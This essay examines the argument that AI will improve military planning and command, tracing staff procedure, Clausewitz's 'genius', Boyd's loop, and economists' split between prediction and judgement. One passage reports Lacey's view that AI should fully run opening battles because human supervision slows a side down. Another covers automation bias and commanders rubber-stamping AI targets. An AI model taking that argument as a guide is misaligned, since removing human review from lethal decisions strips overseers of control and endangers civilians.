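# The "Injection of Genius" Argument: AI in Military Planning and Command Decisions

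## Military planning, command and Clausewitz's idea of genius

The "injection of genius" argument holds that commanders who use artificial intelligence (AI) will fight and deter better because AI lifts the limit on how much human staffs can think through before an operation begins. The argument links the planning work of a military headquarters to the word "genius". Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* staff colleges still teach, gave that word a military meaning that differs from the everyday one.

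### What commanders and staffs do

A commander decides what a unit will try to achieve, which risks it will run and where its main effort will go, and is responsible for the result. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, lists decision-making among a commander's most important responsibilities at every level, especially in combat. Commanders also have to get tired and frightened people to carry out the decision, which is a separate skill.

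The staff is the group of officers who gather information, develop options and write orders for the commander. A platoon leader with thirty soldiers needs no staff, but a brigade has several thousand soldiers, with tanks, guns, engineers and fuel trucks, and no single officer can keep track of enemy movements, artillery ranges and road conditions at once. Armies therefore divide the work among sections. In a U.S. brigade, the S1 section handles personnel, the S2 intelligence, the S3 operations and the S4 supply. At division, the next level up, the same sections use the letter G. According to *Responsibilities and Duties of Battalion Brigade and Division Staff Officers* (2005), an executive officer, who is also second in command, supervises the staff of a battalion or brigade, and a chief of staff does so at division. The numbered sections form the coordinating staff. The Army model in Boise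 State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) adds a special staff, mostly technical experts, and a personal staff, who work directly for the commander.

Staff sections can work at the same time, each on the part it knows, but someone then has to fit the parts together, and weak staffs tend to fail at this. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, found that inexperienced battalion staffs typically end up with one main planner, who concentrates on movement and manoeuvre and neglects the rest of the plan. The U.S. Army's *Planning* describes an example of what can result, evidently from an exercise. A commander sent two tank companies forward with an order that gave only his intent. Both attacked hard and within that intent, but on a wide front and without supporting each other. The enemy destroyed them one after the other, and then destroyed the mechanised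 infantry who followed.

### From mission to order

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the seven-step method a U.S. Army staff uses to turn a mission into an order. Other Western forces use closely related methods.

1. *Receipt of mission.* A task arrives from the headquarters above, or the commander sees one coming. The staff collects maps, orders and its own current estimates. The executive officer draws up a timeline with an allowance for each step, the commander gives initial guidance, and a first "warning order" goes out so that subordinate units can begin to prepare.
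2. *Mission analysis.* The staff works out what the problem is. It studies the order from above, the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilians in the area, lists the tasks that the order states or implies, and separates facts from assumptions. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) breaks this step into eighteen smaller ones. The commander makes a separate analysis meanwhile, so as to be able to judge the staff's.
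3. *Course of action development.* A course of action (COA) is one complete option for carrying out the mission. The staff drafts several. U.S. Marine planners, whose method is similar, put each draft to five tests, which the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists: the COA must be feasible with the time, space and resources at hand, acceptable in cost, suitable to the purpose, distinguishable from the other COAs, and complete.
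4. *Course of action analysis.* This is the war game. The staff talks or plays each COA through against a COA of the enemy, usually with the intelligence officer as the enemy: own action, enemy reaction, own counteraction. It notes where the plan breaks and where the commander will face a decision.
5. *Course of action comparison.* The staff scores the surviving COAs against criteria that it set during mission analysis, and recommends one.
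6. *Course of action approval.* The commander chooses, changes or rejects.
7. *Orders production, dissemination and transition.* The staff writes the order, issues it, and hands the plan over to the officers who will run the operation.

The U.S. Army's field manual on commanders and staffs, *FM 6-0* (2015), contained a chapter on the method until the Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) replaced it. Division staffs still plan this way. According to the Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), they meet before the fighting starts and write one order that covers the whole expected conflict, or at least several stages of it.

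The method takes practice. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, compared it to a weapon that needs a trained crew and reported that staffs who had practised it beforehand did better at the Army's combat training centres. In 2015, the Center for Army Lessons Learned recorded that trainers at those centres described a marked loss of the skill. Units short of time often skipped steps, which most trainers thought was the wrong remedy. Early mistakes grow more serious as planning goes on, because each step builds on the one before.

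### A brigade with 24 hours

If a brigade receives a mission 24 hours before the operation must begin, its staff has 8 hours to plan, because Army custom allows a headquarters one third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below. If each battalion follows the same rule, it takes 5 hours 20 minutes of the remaining 16 hours, and a company then takes about 3 hours 30 minutes. That leaves the platoons roughly 7 hours to plan, rehearse, move and sleep. Warning orders help by letting the levels work in parallel, but any hour the brigade overruns is still lost to the units below, which are already short of time. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) contrasts the four to eight hours that schools give junior leaders with the one or two they may get in the field, without sleep or a clear picture of the enemy.

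The executive officer might share out the 8 hours like this (the figures are illustrative, and real staffs vary):

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | 30 minutes |
| Mission analysis | 2 hours |
| COA development | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| COA analysis (war game) | 2 hours |
| COA comparison and approval | 30 minutes |
| Orders production | 1 hour 30 minutes |

Mission analysis is hard to shorten because everything later depends on it, and so is writing the order, because the battalions cannot act without it. A staff that is short of time therefore spends less of it on the steps in between, developing and testing options.

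The staff has only two hours for the war game, which is too little to be thorough. If the operation has four critical events, such as a river crossing or the commitment of the reserve, and each takes fifteen minutes to play through, then testing one friendly course of action (COA) against one enemy COA takes an hour. A thorough staff would test three of its own COAs against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous COAs, which makes six games and six hours. In two hours, it can test one of its COAs against both enemy COAs, which leaves it no alternative to compare, or two of its COAs against one enemy COA, which leaves the other enemy COA unexamined. Running the games at the same time helps little because every game needs the same few experts.

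Even six games would cover only a small part of what might happen. If each side had only three sensible choices at each of the four events, there would be nine combinations per event and 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 ways the battle could go. Most of these are not worth considering, and an experienced officer discards them without noticing, but risks overlooking the few that deserve attention.

Commanders who are short of time may direct the staff to develop a single COA, so they make the main choice themselves before the analysis begins. Once an operation is under way, the Army has a quicker technique, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* explains that leaders who use it skip the decision criteria and the comparison of COAs, and look for a timely answer within the commander's intent instead of the best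 answer, as they would in the MDMP. They do much of the analysis in their heads.

### Clausewitz on genius

Clausewitz knew staff work from experience, having served as chief of staff to a Prussian corps in the Waterloo campaign of 1815. In Book One, Chapter 3 of *On War*, he examines the qualities that let some commanders decide well where others cannot. He treats genius as the combination of mind and temperament that war demands, rather than as boundless talent. He describes it as "an harmonious association of powers", in which one may predominate but none may conflict with the others.

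War demands these powers because it involves what Clausewitz reduces to danger, physical effort, uncertainty and chance. Danger calls for courage, and physical effort for toughness of body and mind. These qualities and good sense are enough to make a capable soldier, but dealing with uncertainty and chance takes more. He writes that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in clouds of uncertainty. A later English translation uses "fog", and soldiers now speak of the fog of war. Chance then upsets what the commander has worked out. News also arrives piece by piece, so a commander can become less sure while learning more.

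In a later chapter, Clausewitz uses the word "friction" for the difference between war on paper and war as people live it. Everything in war is simple, he says, but the simplest thing is difficult. He compares the commander to a traveller who expects an easy last stage before nightfall and then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and hills in the dark. Any individual in an army can cause a delay, and the enemy adds to the difficulty. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, stresses Clausewitz's point that each side reacts to the other, so neither can predict the effects of its own actions with certainty.

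Clausewitz thinks a commander needs two things above all to get through this. One is *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance. Cavalry officers used the phrase for judging distance and time by eye, but the idea may be much older. *Shrewdness, coup d'œil, and genius* (Rapin, 2023) compares eighteenth-century treatises on war with ancient Greek ones to test whether the Greeks had an equivalent. Clausewitz applies the phrase mainly to the mind's eye, meaning the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind misses or reaches only after long examination and reflection.

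The second half of that definition applies to staff work. The MDMP is a form of long examination and reflection, divided among many officers and carried out in a fixed sequence. For some problems, then, a good staff with enough time might reach the conclusion that a gifted commander sees at once. In the brigade's 8 hours, coup d'oeil would show mostly in what the commander leaves out, such as COAs the staff need not draft and enemy moves it need not wargame.

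The other quality is determination, which the older translation calls resolution. It is courage in the face of responsibility, whereas coup d'oeil is a matter of insight. Determination ends doubt when the grounds for a decision are insufficient, and a commander needs it only then. Clausewitz traces it to a special bent of the intellect that makes a person fear wavering more than anything else. He attributes it to "a strong head rather than to a brilliant one". Some people see keenly into hard problems and accept responsibility, yet still cannot decide. Others decide briskly as junior officers but lose this ability when promoted, as they begin to see the consequences of a wrong decision.

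Besides coup d'œil (quick insight) and determination, Clausewitz says a commander needs presence of mind, firmness under a single blow, staunchness under many, and the self-command to reason despite strong feeling. When losses mount and soldiers lose heart, the commander's will alone has to keep them going. In doubtful cases, Clausewitz's rule is to keep to one's first opinion until a clear conviction forces a change. He knows that this can become obstinacy, which he distinguishes by its motive. An obstinate commander resists better judgement because he dislikes being contradicted.

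Genius in this sense requires more than high intelligence. Clausewitz does think intellect is necessary. People with little of it can act without hesitation, but he does not count this as determination, because they never weighed the matter. Yet very clever people often lack determination, and he considers truth by itself a weak motive for action. He does not mean inventiveness either. He sees no great feat of mind in the idea of turning an enemy's position, which armies have used a thousand times. He would rather entrust a country to searching minds than inventive ones, and to cool heads than fiery ones.

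Clausewitz does not think success in battle is enough to make a general a genius either. He denies the title to Charles XII of Sweden, despite his famous campaigns, because Charles could not make his military skill serve a higher political purpose. A general in supreme command must also be a statesman. Clausewitz agrees with Napoleon that many of a general's questions would make mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler. But he thinks the general needs an intuitive grasp of the truth and a sense of the whole, which let him dismiss a thousand half-formed notions that would exhaust an ordinary mind.

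### Boyd's loop, and three definitions

Modern officers more often discuss quick decisions in terms taken from John Boyd (1927–1997), a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In briefings from the 1970s onwards, he described combat as a contest between two sides, each going through a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what has been observed in the light of training, experience, culture and earlier information. The side that completes its loop faster changes the situation before the other has finished responding to the last change, so the slower side keeps acting on outdated information. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, though summaries often reduce his idea to speed. A fast side that misreads the situation only makes its mistakes sooner. His last diagram includes a path straight from orientation to action, for people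 skilled enough to act without a deliberate decision, an ability close to coup d'oeil.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making the attack look likely to fail or to bring unacceptable losses. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment when the threat is retaliation, and deterrence by denial when the defender's strength makes the attack look hopeless. Both depend on what the adversary believes, so a strength that the adversary doesn't know about or doesn't believe in has no deterrent effect.

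A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. Examples include a program that ranks supply routes by travel time and one that marks possible vehicles in drone footage for an analyst to check.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including analyses and draft plans. During training, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It writes an answer one fragment at a time. Many current models can also read images and operate other software, such as a map program or a combat simulation.

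## The argument and its four premises

The phrase "injection of genius" appears to have no published source. The nearest wording in print may be in Asia Times, where a contributor who had run planning experiments at Marine Corps University wrote that even basic large language models can "inject creative, data-driven options into the planning process". The argument itself is common, though people usually make only part of it. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the U.S. military, makes nearly all of it. The paper claims that such systems can handle complexity that "would swamp even the best human staff". By running thousands of scenarios in parallel, they would let U.S. forces plan far faster than an adversary can decide, and an adversary who knew this would see less point in attacking.

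Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The time and mental capacity of planners limit how good military plans can be.
2. AI relieves that limit.
3. Commanders take up the gain, using good advice and rejecting bad.
4. Better decisions bring better results, either in war or by deterring it.

The conclusion that commanders who use AI will fight and deter better follows only if all four premises hold. AI might let the brigade staff with 8 hours to plan play all six war games instead of two. But if the staff is wrong about where the enemy keeps its reserve, the four extra games will repeat the mistake, because the problem wasn't a lack of time. And if the software cannot calculate how long a tank column takes to reach a river, the staff will get six games with wrong timings instead of two with correct ones. War gamers at the Army War College had a similar problem in May 2025, when they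 used Donovan, Scale AI's system for military users, in a week-long operational war game. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan lacked computational and geospatial abilities that planning requires.

The commander can also waste a sound analysis. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) cites a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and decided more slowly as they questioned the system's logic. Commanders can also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, and follow bad advice because a machine produced it. Finally, a force may plan and strike efficiently without achieving its government's aims in the war. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, Marine Corps War College professor James Lacey credits the AI-powered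 targeting system Smart Maven with making possible more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) contends that strategic air power failed in that war, even with AI's help.

If a premise fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect commanders to do better with AI, but this would not prove that they do worse. Modest doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should see about a 41 percent chance that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises are probably not fully independent, since commanders may find it easier to use a system well if its advice is usually good, so the combined chance is likely somewhat higher.

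### Faster staff, wider choice or better strategist

Advocates of the argument differ widely in how much they expect from AI. The most modest claim is that it works as a faster staff. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made this case to Breaking Defense in January 2021. He described a command post as tents full of people on phones and email, with dozens or hundreds more watching drone and satellite video for targets. When the commander asks for information the staff does not have, officers must make more calls, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. Groen wanted AI to do the watching and sorting and to feed a display that lets one commander take in the whole battle. He connected this with Clausewitz's *coup d'oeil* but said that AI is "not going to turn everybody into a Napoleon". He also expected a smaller headquarters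 to be harder for enemy missiles to find.

Five years later, U.S. officers say some of this has been done. Newsmax's *Military Officials* (2026), relaying a NewsNation report, cites Lieutenant General Jeth Rey as saying that tasks which once took hours or days of spreadsheets and layered approvals now take minutes or seconds. Lacey puts the gain in targeting at fivefold from Smart Maven and a further tenfold from adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, or fiftyfold in all. These are advocates' figures, and a target is a smaller and more separable problem than a plan. But a much smaller gain would still help a staff. If software took an hour off the brigade's mission analysis and another off writing the order, the staff would have four hours for war games instead of two and could play four of the six.

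A larger claim is that AI gives commanders more options. William Barry and Blair Wilcox make this claim in War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, about an "AI-enabled strategic advisor" that Barry had spent ten years developing. They contrast tired officers hastily listing courses of action with an untiring adviser whose suggestions "augment the human imagination". In a war game for 23 two-star generals about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific, one student asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective. The system calculated about six hours and suggested several ways the command could support the move. A Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan.

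In a War College seminar, the same system listed the three main lessons of a day's class. The instructor wrote them on the whiteboard, then saw that two principles were missing and a third needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox count this as a success because it gave the class a deeper understanding than it would otherwise have reached. They may be right, but they offer no comparison with a class that worked without the system. The gain also came from an expert who knew the material well enough to notice the gaps, and a planning team in a crisis may not have such an expert.

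RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) makes the same claim with numbers, contrasting the three plans a commander might traditionally ask for with the thousands of repetitions that a generative wargaming platform at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is expected to run on a desktop computer. The two numbers measure different things, because running one COA a thousand times shows how its result varies with luck and the enemy's moves but does not produce another COA. A computer could play all 6,561 versions of the brigade's battle without finding a good idea that nobody had listed among each side's choices. Language models might provide such ideas, since they can draft new options as well as test old ones.

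Hill and Blair's boldest claim is that advanced AI systems will far surpass humans at strategic judgement in certain complex domains. Their evidence comes mostly from games. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that experts first thought was a mistake. Strategists disagree about whether such play shows the kind of insight war requires. Hill and Blair think it does, or will, and want commanders to be able to carry out AI plans confidently "even when their underlying genius remains a mystery". They compare such a commander to General Sherman, who in 1863 predicted that Ulysses Grant's march on Vicksburg would fail, obeyed anyway, and saw it succeed. But they acknowledge that Sherman knew and trusted Grant.

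Lacey goes further and argues that beyond 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive opening battles of a war. He thinks a side that insists on human supervision of those battles will lose because it must slow down to let the humans act. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He concedes that AGI may come late or never, but thinks a version specialised for war is inevitable. He also accepts that such systems may fail badly when they encounter something outside their training data, and that soldiers will still have to hold ground.

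Chinese officers have discussed the same prospect. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defense University, wrote about AGI in the army newspaper PLA Daily in January 2025. Hu was chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, and they expect it to react faster and know more than any human. But they would not put it in command, because they think it cannot grasp the practical side of war and its opacity may create a new fog of war. They would use AI as a partner that enlarges "tactical imagination" and remains under human control. Their position is closer to the War College's than to Lacey's.

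The stronger the claim made for AI, the harder it is for the commander to judge its plans. A staff officer can check a travel time against a map, but judging whether an unfamiliar COA is better than a familiar one takes experience and some of the time that AI was supposed to save. If AI thinks better than every human, nobody can check its plan by following its reasoning. Hill and Blair propose a different check, based on artillery practice, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the firing data agree. Several separately built AI systems would analyse the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if they converged. If they disagreed, a human would step in. This should catch errors peculiar to one system, but it would miss an error that all the systems had learned from similar data. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call a similar danger "algorithmic monoculture"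 in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*.

### Augmentation and substitution

AI can augment a commander's thinking or substitute for it. It augments the thinking of a commander who reads the courses of action the software drafted, sees that the most attractive one leaves a bridge unguarded, and reworks it. It substitutes for the thinking of a commander who approves whatever is at the top of the list. The difference matters to the argument because a commander who no longer weighs the advice cannot reject the bad parts of it, so the quality of the decision depends entirely on the software.

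According to Newsmax, U.S. defence officials told NewsNation that AI should enhance human decision-making, not replace it. An article in War Room (2025) calls this approach "humans with AI", in which people keep control of the key choices. The article also questions a common argument for it, that human intuition works too well for AI to beat.

AI does not necessarily augment commanders just because they keep formal control. Lacey repeats a report that early in the Gaza war Israel's Lavender system identified targets so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide whether to engage. A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine shows the same problem in planning. A system called DELPHI, which the army bought to speed up its planning, fills a commander's screen with drafted strike orders and a template for notifying NATO that she did not request. Her staff waits for her to decide.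 She can still refuse, but she has to argue against a finished plan with no time to make another.

Other writers think augmentation is the wrong goal. In Lacey's scheme, AI takes over the fighting, but people decide whether to start the war, and AI-human teams write the commander's intent beforehand. That document might run to tens of thousands of pages because it has to guide every decision the machines make. The teams would test its branches in thousands of simulations. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* similarly proposes that leaders stop treating AI agents as tools that only augment humans. Commanders would direct the agents as they direct subordinates, through a mission and a statement of intent, and would bear all the risk, because an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions.

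Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that AI "reconstitutes rather than augments" command judgement. A commander's intuition develops through practice, so a commander who defers to a machine gets less practice and gradually loses the ability to disagree with it. If they are right, AI that begins by augmenting a commander's judgement may end up replacing it without anyone deciding that it should. The argument is plausible, but it concerns careers of twenty or thirty years, and officers have worked with these systems for only a few years.

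### Do time and mental capacity limit plans?

Breaking Defense's article on Groen gives the historical case for the first premise. Napoleon could stand on a hill, survey the battlefield and send an aide on horseback with an order. By Gettysburg, in 1863, battles had grown too big for one commander to see, and armies responded with telegraphs, telephones, radios and legions of staff officers. The dates are a little too neat, since Clausewitz was already chief of staff to a corps in 1815, but the direction seems right. Groen, who had spent decades as a Marine intelligence officer, had seen the result firsthand. In another Breaking Defense article, he recalled that staffs combined intelligence, fires, manoeuvre and logistics by hand, in separate compartments and very slowly. Adding officers gives a headquarters more capacity to think but also more people to coordinate.

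Barry and Wilcox describe how six planners at the headquarters of U.S. Army Europe and Africa drew up options for placing forces along NATO's eastern flank in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Four were graduates of the School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains many of the Army's planners, and the others were an Army strategist and a logistics planner. The commanding general wanted to assure allies of U.S. support and deter any attack on NATO territory. The planners had to judge whether large numbers of troops and vehicles could make complicated moves, with little time to do research or consult outside experts. Sometimes they had only a map and what they already knew. Their first recommendations were often informed guesses by a few mid-grade officers, a situation that Barry and Wilcox say experienced planners would recognise.

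The case supports the premise, but less firmly than it first appears. Barry and Wilcox do not show that the options were poor, or that the general would have chosen differently with better ones, and they tell the story to introduce a tool that Barry built. The six lacked some data and expert advice that extra hours of thinking would not have supplied. Their aims also conflicted, because troops near the Russian border reassure allies but may provoke Russia. How much provocation to risk is a choice for the general and his political superiors.

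Conflicts of this sort may be the more common problem. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan, writing in War on the Rocks about sustained use of language models in campaign planning, argues that failure "rarely stems from insufficient information" and comes instead from not setting priorities when the objectives cannot all be met. The models greatly reduced the time and effort of drafting and revising a coherent plan, but they could not determine which objective should take priority. Because the planner used the tools in live planning, this account is better evidence than a prediction, but it comes from one headquarters and concerns campaigns that staffs plan over long periods.

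The fall of France in 1940 shows how a plan can fail even when its makers have had plenty of time. France declared war on Germany in September 1939 and Germany attacked in May 1940, so General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had eight months to refine his plan. He expected the main attack in Belgium and the southern Netherlands, so he sent his best mobile forces there. He assumed that the wooded hills of the Ardennes, further south, would delay any large armoured force long enough for reserves to arrive. The main attack came through the Ardennes. German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the armies in Belgium. In a 1938 map exercise, the French general Prételat had estimated that German forces could reach the Meuse through the Ardennes in about sixty hours, which is about how long they took in 1940. The high command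 had thought him too pessimistic.

Breaking Defense blames the defeat on French staff processes from the First World War, which could not keep up with an enemy that used engines and radio. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, stresses Germany's successful deception and huge gamble. He notes that the Allies could have cut off and encircled the German force if they had understood the plan sooner and moved troops to the Ardennes. Both accounts can be right because they apply to different periods. After 10 May, slow staff work lost the French days they did not have, and a faster staff might have saved them. Before 10 May, a faster staff would mostly have helped Gamelin plan more efficiently to send his reserves to the wrong place. An AI that generated more options might have suggested the Ardennes attack, but Prételat had already raised that possibility.

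Other failures fit the premise even less well. Weisiger points out that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan. Gallitelli cites Robert McNamara, U.S. Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War, who tried to measure progress by body counts. The mistake was in what officials chose to count, so calculating faster would not have corrected it.

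So the premise holds for some kinds of planning and fails for others. It is most convincing when notice is short, the staff has most of the facts it needs, and the commander has already settled the aims. The brigade with 24 hours meets these conditions, as does a headquarters trying to keep up with a battle in progress. The six planners met them only partly. The premise is least convincing for plans that a headquarters has months to prepare, such as a single division order meant to cover a whole expected conflict. The staff writing that order is closer to Gamelin's situation in the winter of 1939, and extra planning capacity would help it mainly if it used that capacity to challenge its own assumptions.

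## Whether a machine can supply a commander's insight

The second premise is that AI lets planners think through more than they otherwise could. For much staff work nobody disputes this in principle, since a program can sort reports and add up fuel faster than officers can. The dispute is over whether AI can supply *coup d'oeil*, or do the kind of rethinking that Gamelin's headquarters failed to do in the winter of 1939. If only people can have such insight, AI adds to a commander's staff without adding any genius.

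### The case against human intuition

Gerras and Hill, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, think that soldiers overrate human insight. (Hill made a bolder claim with Blair a year later.) In a three-part series, which War Room's *Beyond Intuition* dates to September 2024, they question the belief that human intuition can do something no machine can, which underlies the U.S. policy of keeping a human in control of high-stakes decisions. Following Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, they define intuition as solving a problem quickly without being able to describe in detail how. They then separate three things that people mean by the word.

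Some people use "insight" to mean access to truth through a spiritual source. Gerras and Hill set this meaning aside because no test could show a believer to be wrong. Others mean the gut feelings our ancestors evolved, which often serve us well but also suggest that the earth is flat and that attractive people are smarter. It does not matter that a machine has not evolved as we did, because it should be judged by whether it helps people reach their goals, even if its methods are not human.

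The third meaning, expert intuition, is the closest to coup d'oeil, and research has found both strengths and weaknesses in it. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers at work. He found that an experienced fire officer compares the fire in front of him with fires he remembers, picks the first approach that seems to fit, and checks whether it will work. If it won't, he considers another. He is fast and often right, though he never scores several options against each other as a staff does in the MDMP. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better. Experts are overconfident, give weight to irrelevant facts, and often reach different conclusions when they see the same data twice.

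To reconcile the two, Gerras and Hill turn to Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for his work on judgement. He held that expert intuition deserves trust only if the expert practises repeatedly in a fairly regular environment and gets prompt, clear feedback. A fire officer may attend hundreds of fires and see within minutes whether the water is working, but a general may command in only one large war, where feedback is late and unclear. Commanders who make the worst mistakes may not live to learn from them, while a machine can survive its mistakes and go on learning. So human insight should be weakest in complex and uncertain conditions, where its defenders think it is strongest.

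Gerras and Hill want the people who fund research to assume that humans have no inherent advantage over machines. They do not claim that machines already have better insight than commanders, and they concede that expert intuition may prove to be a human advantage. They worry that a country convinced of human superiority will never build the systems that could test that belief, while its rivals do.

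This is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but a weaker reason to expect insight from a machine, because Kahneman's conditions apply to machines too. A program that loses a thousand simulated battles gets plenty of practice and feedback, but it learns about the simulation. Meehl's formulas also dealt with problems that had few possible outcomes (a patient relapses or doesn't), relevant facts that fitted on a form, and many similar cases over which to average the score. A brigade commander choosing where to cross a river has no complete list of outcomes and will make that crossing only once.

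### Orientation and abduction

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, defends the human commander using Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He relies most on the orienting step, which Boyd thought shapes even what a person notices. Nearly all current AI uses machine learning, which trains programs on examples and fills gaps in information with patterns from past data. Johnson accepts that this speeds up standardised work such as satellite navigation and logistics, but he thinks it cannot do the orienting, because war keeps producing situations unlike the examples. There are hardly any examples of nuclear crises, so a program would have to learn from invented ones. Enemies also rarely keep to the rules and often try to change them.

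In his view, people bring to a new situation such things as rules of thumb, the ability to examine their own thinking, and abductive reasoning, which logicians distinguish from deduction and induction.

- *Deduction* draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. A bridge can bear 40 tonnes and a tank weighs 60, so the tank cannot safely cross.
- *Induction* generalises from cases. On nine of the last ten occasions, enemy guns shelled a crossing site within twenty minutes of the bridging trucks' arrival, so they will probably do so next time.
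- *Abduction* looks for the explanation that would best account for puzzling facts. The trucks arrive for the eleventh time and the guns stay silent. The enemy's radios have also gone quiet, and villagers behind its lines are leaving. The enemy may have run out of shells, or be withdrawing, or be moving its guns to support an attack elsewhere.

The record of ten crossings isn't enough to choose among those explanations, but the commander has to act on one of them. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article published by the CIA, describes abduction as the most common kind of inference in intelligence work. Induction has its own weakness, because its conclusions are never certain. Gallitelli illustrates this with an old, apocryphal story in which people feed data about the Vietnam War into a computer, ask when they will win, and go home for the weekend. On Monday they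 find a card that reads "You won in 1965."

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, use this distinction to make the sharpest version of the objection. They argue that command decisions need abduction, machine learning works by induction, and neither can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make AI much more useful in command. Barry and Wilcox, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, extend the argument to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Because such a model learns from what people have already written, they expect it to hold back new ideas in unforeseen circumstances. Barry and Wilcox, who teach officers, had earlier praised an AI adviser for enlarging the imagination. They now want systems that combine language models with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules and give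 the same answer every time. In reply to Gerras and Hill, they accept that human intuition may well hold machines back in campaigns and battles, but argue that strategy calls for a coup d'oeil that takes in violence, enmity and hatred.

The weak step in the abduction objection is its inference from how a system learned to what it can do afterwards. Commanders' explanations also come from their reading and experience, and Klein's fire officers understand a new fire through old ones. If experience can teach a person to explain the unfamiliar, training might teach a machine to do it, and the way to find out is to test it. Abduction also means different things to different authors. For Johnson, it is inference to the best explanation, which a system can do well or badly. Barry and Wilcox define it as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable", which describes a situation more than a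 method. Nobody reasons well about the unknowable, so a general who guesses right about it has been lucky.

### What stays scarce when prediction is cheap

Another argument, from economics, does not depend on what kind of logic a machine uses. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information about the present or the future, such as whether a shape under the trees is a tank or how long a column will take to reach a river. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

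Suppose that software gives a commander two options for a river crossing (the figures are invented). The northern site has a 70 percent chance of success and would result in 40 casualties, while the southern site has a 50 percent chance and would result in 10. Let V be the value of a successful crossing, measured in the casualties the commander would accept for a certain success. The northern site is worth 0.7V − 40 and the southern 0.5V − 10, so the northern site is better only if V is more than 150. Better software could correct the estimates of success and casualties, but it could not supply V, which depends on the purpose of the crossing and the losses the rest of the campaign can bear.

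When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. If the price of bread falls, for example, people buy more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this principle to war in *Prediction and Judgment* (International Security, 2022) and conclude that AI makes people more important there. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement, and both are scarce in war.

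How the work then divides depends on the task. If a commander can say in advance exactly which action should follow from which prediction, machines can apply that one judgement many times over, and authority moves to the top. If the right action depends on local detail, every new prediction calls for another judgement, and more of these fall to junior officers. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks accordingly:

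| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Hard judgements** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay place staff planning in the category where people and machines share the work, and they warn that people must put a lot of effort into guiding and checking the machine there. That effort may limit how far thousands of simulations can free a commander, as some hope they will. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, an economic model of the same distinction between prediction and judgement, assumes that judgement takes effort because someone has to think about the payoff in each possible situation. In the model, easier prediction makes judgement more valuable only as long as judging is not too difficult.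 A commander can weigh three outcomes of a river crossing with some care, but with 6,561 outcomes, somebody must decide beforehand which differences matter or leave that to the software.

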